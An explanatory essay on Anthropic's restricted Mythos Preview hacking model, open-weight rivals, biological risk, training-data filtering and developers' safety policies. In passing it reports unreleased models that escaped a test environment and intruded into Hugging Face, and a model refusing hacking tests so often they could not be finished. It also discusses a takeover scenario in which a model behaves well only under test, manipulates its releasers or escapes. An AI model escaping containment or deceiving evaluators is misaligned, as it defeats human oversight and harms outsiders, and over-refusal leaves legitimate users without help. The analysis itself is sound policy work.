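Attackers do not seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share. Most of the fall was in zero-days, here meaning flaws that attackers were already using when the public learned of them.

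The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell because firms published more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. For example, if a group of firms used to publish 1,000 flaws and now publishes 2,300, and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.6% even though no attacks were prevented. Mosk estimates a similar drop, to about 0.5%.

Mosk interprets the pattern as a sign that defenders reached flaws before attackers did. That may be right, but attackers might never have found many of the additional flaws. The study is good evidence that publishing the flaws did not lead to a wave of attacks on these firms, but weaker evidence that the head start reduced attacks.

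The comparison has other limits. Anthropic did not pick its partners at random, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened disclosure after the launch and found none. He also compared the Glasswing firms with large firms outside China, and in that comparison the share of zero-days still fell, by about 60% instead of 70%. That comparison has to stop in May because the June expansion may have given some of the comparison firms access. Some partners may also have used OpenAI's restricted models, in which case Mythos Preview explains only part of the drop.

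The restriction also affected independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and often earn a bounty for each one. They did not get the model. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were no less likely to be active than before. Companies without access may have gained some protection indirectly, because researchers who could no longer compete with Mythos Preview turned to those companies' software instead.

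### Patches that users have not installed

Mosk's data end with the vendor's fix. They do not show when, or whether, users installed it.

Open-source projects often publish repaired code before they release the finished update. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examines this gap for a set of Firefox patches. The median gap was 19 days, which is fast for the industry. Business software typically takes many weeks or months to repair.

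Epoch AI used this gap in an autumn experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into attacks on Firefox. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that the model needed 12 to 48 hours for each attack. The attacks also relied on a flaw that was not yet public, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

Firefox had been one of Glasswing's clearest successes, but an open-weight model could still break into it in the autumn. Fixing old flaws does not shorten the time between publishing a new fix and getting it to users. Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to reproduce the attack in Google's Chrome and failed. A stronger model might succeed, but the failure shows that the same open-weight model can be far more dangerous to one browser than to another.

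### Open-weight models arrive

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, ten weeks after the Glasswing announcement. It was much weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies had found it as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

GLM-5.2 could not yet do what Anthropic was most worried about, so it was too early to conclude that the most advanced hacking abilities could not be contained. Some commentators nevertheless thought the debate was over. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) cited a warning that week from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He took it to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone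 could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (14 August 2026) reported that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark for finding known flaws.

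Z.ai then held back GLM-5.3 in a similar way to Anthropic, though for a much shorter time. It first gave the model only to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights because of the risk of cyberattacks, even though its business depends on open weights. It did not wait for defenders to finish any particular work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

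The first Glasswing partners had a little over 18 weeks between the announcement and Z.ai's, plus whatever time they had in March. The 150 organisations admitted in June had about ten weeks. When the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out, a software developer who writes as jyn argued that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme were running out of time. jyn thought that AI could now find and fix flaws faster than people could, and that the remaining difficulty was deploying the fixes.

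### "Black October"

In the second half of October, so many serious flaws and attacks became public that security specialists began to speak of "Black October". Sundararajan's *Black October* starts the sequence on 17 October, when a researcher reported weak private keys behind certificates from eMudhra, an Indian company. Browsers use a website's certificate to check that the site is genuine, so anyone who worked out the keys could have impersonated real sites.

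The worst case involved PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Its maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of a patch, due on 21 October, for two critical flaws that could let an outsider take control of a server. The notice was meant to help defenders prepare. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that somebody accidentally released a video demonstrating the problem, and that others worked out the details more than 12 hours before the patch was due. Governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline, and several European government websites went offline.

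Cloudflare's chief executive said attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions afterwards. The official patch did not cover older versions of PHP, which many sites still use. Volunteers, including the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý, helped supply updates for those versions.

By 22 October, the software company GitLab had announced a patch for a flaw with the highest possible severity score, and Oracle had fixed one in the programming language Java that scored 9.1 out of 10. Microsoft had issued its largest update ever, for more than 1,400 flaws. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, people apparently found many of these flaws with Claude's help.

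Much of this news was about defenders succeeding. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that PHP could be attacked in this way but had never managed to build a working attack. In 2026, two security groups found the flaws independently, one with OpenAI's models and the other with models developed inside Wiz, a security company owned by Google. Both groups told the maintainers, whereas nobody would have had any warning if criminals had found the flaws first.

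The attackers' side of "Black October" is harder to assess. The Center for AI Safety cites a Reuters report that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and a Microsoft report of automated attacks on hundreds of organisations. It does not tie either set of attacks to a particular model. Many people also suspected AI in an attack on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets, but nobody had confirmed it. With AI help, the security company Claroty built working exploits against the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6. That shows how easy such an attack has become, but not who carried out the real one or how.

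Even the trend in published flaws is a poor measure of harm, because the count rises whenever defenders find and disclose more of them. Google's threat researchers found that monthly disclosures doubled between January and July, according to IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. But Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that more published flaws need not mean more successful attacks.

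Several industry leaders nevertheless doubted that defenders could keep up. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he no longer believed people could fix every bug. Jason Clinton, a senior security officer at Anthropic, expected there would be too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Both companies sell tools for this work, but the slow repair of open-source flaws gives the two men's worry some support.

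On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, available at first only to a small group of approved customers. According to OpenAI, researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many Linux exploits.

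These are the company's own figures, but if they are roughly right, defenders will need early access more than once. Fixing the flaws one model can find may still leave a product exposed to the next model, and rivals will presumably catch up with that one too.

### Safety, marketing or protection against copying

Some critics doubt that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly for safety. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move". He denies that the model is better than others at finding vulnerabilities, notes that almost none of those it found had a patch, and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust it without releasing the details.

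Independent tests are evidence against part of this charge. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises and completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts. In the US government's tests on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. But these results mostly concern carrying out attacks and building exploits, while Schneier's claim is about finding flaws, where cheaper models were already useful. He could be right about that even though the model was unusually dangerous in other ways.

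Anthropic also had a good reason to withhold some details at first, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but that reason weakens over time. When the company VulnCheck checked the ledger in June, ten findings were still unpublished after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline. Garrity later found three lists that did not match one another or the dashboard. The complaint about poor records is therefore stronger than the suggestion that Anthropic invented the danger.

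The independent developer Simon Willison accepted the safety case on the day of the launch. His post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), reports the company's claim that the software industry needed time to prepare.

Withholding a model also makes it harder for rivals to distil, and Anthropic cared about that. It released Fable 5 in June with hidden safeguards against distillation. Researchers accused the company of misleading its users and trying to hold back open-source work, according to the Stimson Center. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible on 11 June.

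The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about this. Both models were available to the public, unlike Mythos Preview.

A developer can also earn money from a dangerous capability while keeping it from the public. The research firm Gartner expects companies to spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025, and Shao reports that OpenAI sees this market as an important way to gain more business customers. Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual limits on hacking.

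This evidence does not establish Anthropic's motive. Anthropic said it was waiting because it lacked safeguards against misuse, and it released Fable 5 once it claimed to have them. That is consistent with a concern for safety, but also with using the extra two months to prepare defences against copying. Mozilla's repairs protected its users whatever the motive was. The motive matters more for predicting what Anthropic will do when a restriction costs it money.

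### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

The broadest challenge to the restriction comes from Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In an April post there, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argued against alarm over open models but admitted that this case was harder than earlier ones because the weakness of the world's software was already obvious.

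He went further in the autumn, when he judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights had by then been public for over a month with little sign of disaster. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but only as a faster version of the existing trend.

"Black October" followed within weeks, and on 30 October Lambert returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He said he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He expected the whole industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that.

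Lambert also collected some of the April warnings that he thought were exaggerated. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had written that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. Lambert found the writer Zvi Mowshowitz more reasonable, even though he had predicted "chaos", because companies that run large digital products had experienced some of it.

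The weak point in Lambert's argument is the timing. He infers what would have happened in April from what happened after August, but the first Glasswing firms had more than four months to repair their software before then. The weeks after GLM-5.3 came out would have been quiet whether the head start worked or the danger was small from the beginning.

How much the head start can explain depends partly on how many flaws defenders fixed during it. Open-source maintainers had fixed so few of the reported flaws that attackers in late August had nearly the same weaknesses to exploit as they would have had in April. If open-source projects still saw no disaster, that supports Lambert. Defenders had made many more repairs at Firefox and the large companies in Mosk's study, so a calm August there is weaker evidence of what an open release in April would have done.

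Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 are evidence against Lambert's view. He answers that finding an exploit is only one step, since a criminal would also have to set up a website and get people with the right version of Firefox to visit it. This is a real obstacle for a casual attacker, but organised criminals already run such operations.

Lambert and his critics also interpret the strain on emergency responders differently. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that "Black October" had stretched them. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs, but a system near its limit would show the same strain. If October's flaws had all become known in April, the responders would have had less help from AI and would not have had six months of warning. How much worse that would have been depends on how many attackers would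 have used the model, which nobody measured.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights in April and everything else had stayed the same. Mosk's study comes closest, but it compares firms with and without access while the public had none, so it cannot show what attackers would have done with an open Mythos. Before-and-after comparisons do not help much either. Between April and October, public models improved, OpenAI began its own programme and many companies started checking their code because they had heard about Mythos.

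It is also hard to tell which models attackers use. A company that hosts a model can search its records for misuse, but nobody keeps such records when a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on rented servers. Lambert found "little public evidence" of harm from GLM-5.3, but that is less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model, because much of the evidence would stay hidden even if criminals used GLM-5.3 every day.

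## Does the answer change for biological weapons and for AI that acts on its own?

The dispute over Mythos was about hacking, which is probably the hazard best suited to a temporary restriction. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's records system can also help write the patch, so early access gives defenders both warning of the flaw and help fixing it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defence requires investment in AI that can attack, though it acknowledges that realistic attack data is hard to obtain and takes expertise to label.

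The timing is also favourable, but only just. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and business software typically takes weeks or months to repair. The lag and the typical repair time are therefore similar in length, although many volunteer projects took longer to make repairs during the Mythos restriction.

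### Biological defences take longer

A defence against an engineered disease usually involves factories, laws or building work. Suppose that defenders start on the day a developer announces a dangerous capability, and that a rival publishes a comparable model five months later. Withholding then covers only part of the time during which people are unprotected:

Share covered = length of the delay ÷ time needed to put the defence in place (at most 100%)

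| Defence | Time needed | Basis | Share covered by five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update, once the repaired code is public | 19 days | Measured median | 100% |
| Patch for slow-moving business software | 8 months | Assumed | 63% |
| National stockpile of masks and medicines | 18 months | Assumed | 28% |
| Screening by every seller of made-to-order DNA | 3 years | Assumed | 14% |
| Better air filtration in most public buildings | 10 years | Assumed | 4% |

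The assumed times only show orders of magnitude. A willing DNA seller could start checking its orders and customers within months, but a dangerous buyer needs only one seller that doesn't check, so full coverage would probably take laws in many countries. Factories can produce masks quickly once somebody pays for them, but in 2020 many governments could not buy enough when everyone wanted them at once. Improving air filtration requires work on schools, offices and stations, one building at a time.

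Vaccines are missing from the table because work on a vaccine against a new disease normally starts only after the outbreak begins. Scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine about 11 months later. People in many countries waited much longer for a dose. A warning from an AI developer could help governments prepare factories and plan trials, but nobody can test a vaccine against a disease that does not yet exist.

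Early access to the model also helps less than it does with software. A biology model might suggest good vaccine candidates, but it can't much shorten the time it takes to recruit trial volunteers or install ventilation.

When the possible harm is this large, a delay can be very valuable even if nobody uses the time to prepare. To illustrate with invented figures, if public access to a model added a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills ten million people, withholding the model for five months would prevent about 42,000 deaths on average.

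*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, suggests that attackers probably have a larger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but that refusals can reduce biological misuse without hurting defenders as much. Software maintainers need to know where the flaws are, whereas a school can install an air filter without AI help on dangerous viruses. A developer can therefore keep restricting biological help for years with less reason to relax the restriction, though it will protect fewer people once rivals offer the same help.

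### How much do models help?

All of this assumes that a model makes an attack more likely to succeed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public experiment on whether chatbots help beginners with such laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

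The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbot group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

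Other results point to a modest benefit. The chatbot group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible both with no benefit and with more than double the chance of success.

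The chatbots often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. Better answers would help less when a beginner's problem is a lack of manual skill. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who would need less practical instruction and might get more out of expert advice.

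Anthropic judged in 2026 that its models had reached its threshold for helping people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel weapons. The trial doesn't contradict this, because a developer can apply a threshold as a precaution. Anthropic said it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 because it "could not rule out" significant help of this kind (quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*).

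Not all other developers take the same precautions. The nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models on biology and hacking tasks, yet refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

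The US government's results for GLM-5.2 are less stark. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. The wording of the requests may explain much of the disagreement with SaferAI. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so its results show how willing the model was to answer, not how much it would help an attacker.

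Anyone who runs a model's weights themselves can remove its refusals, so a condition for open release has to depend on something harder to undo.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

One option is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

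Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass immediately. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. The filtering takes less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training text.

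The filtered models did much worse on a set of biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the protection by training the models further on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The protection lasted through up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on about 300 million tokens, while safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

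However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant scientific abstract in the question, the filtered models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held up against a user who both retrained the model and gave it documents. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model.

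Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that even the 10,000-step retraining run would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost roughly $50. Getting the text to train on may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless stand-in documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and presume that dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

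Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, examined a case where the data is easy to get. They trained protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text, both with and without proteins from viruses in the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, they improved 99% as much.

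Retraining on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The tests measure how well the models predict features of proteins, and nobody knows how that relates to the risk of an attack.

Filtering is therefore most useful against people who lack the data or skill to retrain a model, including many of those covered by Anthropic's threshold for people with a basic technical background. A well-equipped laboratory could probably undo the filtering, and if it published the restored model, others could use it without that skill. Maiwald and colleagues also suggest restricting access to the most dangerous data. This looks promising because, when they left out only some families of viruses, the models did not make up for the loss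 by learning from the others.

Filtering works better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. Hacking ability comes largely from a general understanding of code, which developers want their models to have. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for hacking, so the model's hacking ability did not come from a small set of hacking manuals.

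*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports a version of this problem with a related method, which marks dangerous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. General text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge for biology, but for hacking the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the same field. Harmless security knowledge is so close to the dangerous kind that the model would otherwise tend to refuse legitimate questions.

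Harmful knowledge can't always be separated cleanly from useful knowledge in biology either. Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder students and scientists who fight disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents removes good material too. They filter individual tokens instead.

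A developer can also give vetted researchers the dangerous knowledge it removes for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted model could search a database of sensitive research only when responding to a trusted user. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model. The developer can then publish the model without that part and give trusted users the complete version.

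*Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. It objects that the same filters can suppress any information a company or government dislikes, and cites a report that Chinese AI companies begin censoring their models by filtering "problematic" information out of the training data. The risk of censorship is a reason for developers to disclose what they remove. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they filtered or how well it worked.

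Filtering is one of the few safe-deployment conditions that a company such as Z.ai, whose business depends on open weights, could meet and still publish its models. Outside testers could check the filtering by measuring how much retraining it takes to restore the missing knowledge. But the condition would have to bind every developer of a comparable model.

### AI that acts before its release

Filtering and vetting address what people do with a model after its release, so neither helps if the model causes harm while its developer is still testing it. The unreleased OpenAI models behind the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, so no condition on public release could have stopped them.

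*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that withholding a model from the public can even increase the danger if the company keeps using it. Employees may use the model for AI research and build a more capable successor, which they also use internally first. The essay's main concern is a takeover, in which an AI system, or a few people who control one, gains power over everybody else. By the time the company considered releasing a model capable of a takeover, earlier models would already have shaped that model's goals through their research.

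A safety check before release might then come too late. The model might behave well only during tests, manipulate the people deciding whether to release it, or escape from the company's computers. Thieves might steal the weights, or competition might push the company into releasing the model anyway.

A long gap between internal and public models also leaves outsiders less able to respond. They know less about what AI can do, and independent safety researchers have to study weaker models, while the developer's power grows. The capability gap can widen even if the delay stays the same length. If a company's own models made its research three times as fast, a six-month delay would put the public behind by what used to be 18 months of progress.

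The essay concludes that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February, and the essay tentatively argues that the company should have released it to the public soon after training. On this view, giving it to selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, would miss most of the benefits of a public release.

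One objection to early release is that it spreads the hazard to everyone else. Criminals would have had Mythos before software companies had patched anything. Rivals could also use the model in their own research or distil it, which would reduce the leader's advantage and bring more powerful models sooner. The essay accepts much of this and calls faster AI research "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. It also predicts that a delay would reduce misuse in the short term but probably increase it in the longer term, with the effect over the next one to five years uncertain.

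Whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on how likely a takeover is compared with catastrophic misuse, and the essay offers judgements about this but no measurements. The Hugging Face intrusion supports its premise that a model can harm outsiders before anyone releases it, but does not show that an earlier release would have helped, since that would have given more people the same abilities.

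Instead of keeping a new model secret, a developer can also release a version with strong safeguards, like Claude Fable 5. This lets people see much of what the model can do without giving all of them its full hacking ability. Delaying public release may also be a first step towards limits on internal use, as the essay concedes. But a developer that withholds a dangerous model from the public still leaves part of the risk unaddressed if it lets the model work unsupervised on its successor.

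### What makes time useful

How quickly defenders can act matters most. Five months may be enough to patch a browser several times, but improving the air in a country's buildings takes much longer. The model's usefulness to defenders also matters, because it determines what they can do with early access and how much they lose without it.

A partial defence can be worth less when a single successful attack would do enormous damage. Suppose ten groups each attempt one attack, and defences have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt. If the attacks are on separate hospitals, the defences prevent 90% of the damage on average. If each group is trying to start a pandemic, there is still a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A pandemic can also reach people who prepared well, whereas a hospital that has patched a software flaw is usually safe from it even if a neighbouring hospital has not.

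For hacking, these features favour giving defenders early access for a limited period so they can repair as much as possible. For biology, they favour keeping safeguards and data filtering for as long as possible. They also favour starting on stockpiles and air filtration before any model is known to be dangerous, since that work doesn't require access to one. For AI that acts on its own, time helps only if the company uses it to make the model safer or contain it better. The condition therefore has to apply before employees give the model real work, months before anyone sets a release date.

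## Do developers keep their conditions when a rival goes ahead?

A developer that holds a model back until its safeguards are adequate gives its rivals time to gain ground. Several large developers have published policies for dangerous models that cover what happens if a competitor goes ahead with weaker safeguards.

### Company policies

Anthropic originally presented its policy as a promise about its own conduct. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, the company would pause if the measures were not ready in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

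Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not happened yet but looked likely. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

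Anthropic's earlier commitments may have been weaker than they looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have got a different impression, and that this was Anthropic's fault. One commenter replied that an earlier description of such policies had promised delays "if needed", which it would be odd to read as "unless others are not delaying".

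Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its classifiers meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons, so a rival's release should not change them. None of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking, so the restriction on Mythos Preview was a separate decision.

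For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic makes two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

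Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of showing that it is careful. The chance that all five do is 33%. Anthropic is still free to pause, as it made explicit in April (Anthropic, 2026), but its policy would not require it to.

Anthropic's policy makes the decision to go ahead more visible. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead with a model partly by what others are doing, it must publish a report that compares it with its competitors and describes the benefits it expects and what it has done to press for regulation. If what others are doing is a major part of the justification, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

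In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a high-risk system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

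Under this last requirement, the minimum level for OpenAI's safeguards depends on how strong a rival's are. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse and a rival's stop 40%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 41% and still meet the requirement. Nearly the only limit left would be the requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that one.

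In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, saying that some are much less useful to society if only one company adopts them. Its own adoption might therefore depend on whether other companies do the same. A rival could weaken the case for a safeguard by not adopting it, even before releasing anything.

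Meta, long the best-known American developer of open-weight models, places a model in the critical tier of its 2025 Frontier AI Framework if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat scenario. Once a rival has published a comparable model, Meta's model may no longer meet that definition, so Meta could leave it out of the critical tier without changing any rule.

### Marginal risk and how it drifts

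*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, gives a more careful version of the reasoning behind these clauses. It proposes six steps for judging how much risk an open model adds. An assessor identifies the threat, the risk that already exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The assessor then looks for evidence of additional risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

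Measuring the marginal risk of a flaw-finding model means comparing an attacker who has the model with one who has only search engines, ordinary hacking tools and existing chatbots. Showing that the model can find a flaw is not enough to establish marginal risk, because the attacker might have found the flaw anyway. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research available at the time was mostly insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. In its January 2025 draft guidance on misuse, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also asks developers to consider what a model adds to existing technology.

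Under Kapoor and colleagues' method, the baseline can still drift as developers repeat the comparison. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk from models already available. Five releases that each add the full 10% would raise the risk by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

The lead on Epoch AI's capability index changed 17 times in less than two and a half years. If each change had raised the risk by 10%, the risk would have grown fivefold. If releases were instead limited to 25% above a fixed starting point, the first two would pass, at 10% and 21%, and the third would fail, at 33%. A fixed baseline stops small increases from accumulating beyond the limit, but it can require a developer to refuse help that people can get from any of its competitors.

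The best argument for the clauses about rivals is that when anyone can download a comparable open-weight model, a refusal hinders honest users and stops hardly any attackers. During the July intrusion, the Hugging Face security team got no help from protected models and turned to an open one. A determined criminal probably knows how to do that, but a hospital's security staff may not.

But a rival's release justifies dropping conditions only if the same people can use the rival's model for the same task. GLM-5.3 can replace a stronger model for turning a published Firefox fix into an exploit, but perhaps not for breaking into two connected company networks. A hosted model is also a weaker justification than open weights, because the rival can later strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model. If the first developer has published its own weights by then, it can't withdraw them.

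The company making the comparison has a financial interest in the result. Commey describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and cause $4 billion of harm. A laboratory that bore 10% of the harm would lose $400 million, which is less than it would earn, so it would release. It would hold back only if it bore more than 25%.

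Now suppose a rival's model would cause $3 billion of that harm anyway. The laboratory's release would add only $1 billion, so the laboratory would have to bear all of the added harm before its profit disappeared. If sharing the market with the rival cut the profit to $500 million, the laboratory would hold back if it bore more than half. Competition can therefore reduce both the harm a release adds and the profit it brings, but a laboratory that assesses its own marginal risk has an incentive to notice only the reduction in harm.

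### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* is a model of the pressure to cut safety, first circulated in 2013 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and then chooses a level of safety between zero and one. The team whose capability minus safety is highest finishes first, and its system causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level.

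How much safety a team gives up depends partly on how much it minds losing to a rival, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. A team with zero enmity is just as happy for a rival to build a safe system as to build one itself, while a team with an enmity of one considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with an enmity of one know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, the size of its lead, because if it chose more, the follower could win by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is therefore 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose 0.4, because the follower would no longer gain by overtaking it with a much more dangerous system. The chance of disaster would then fall to 60%.

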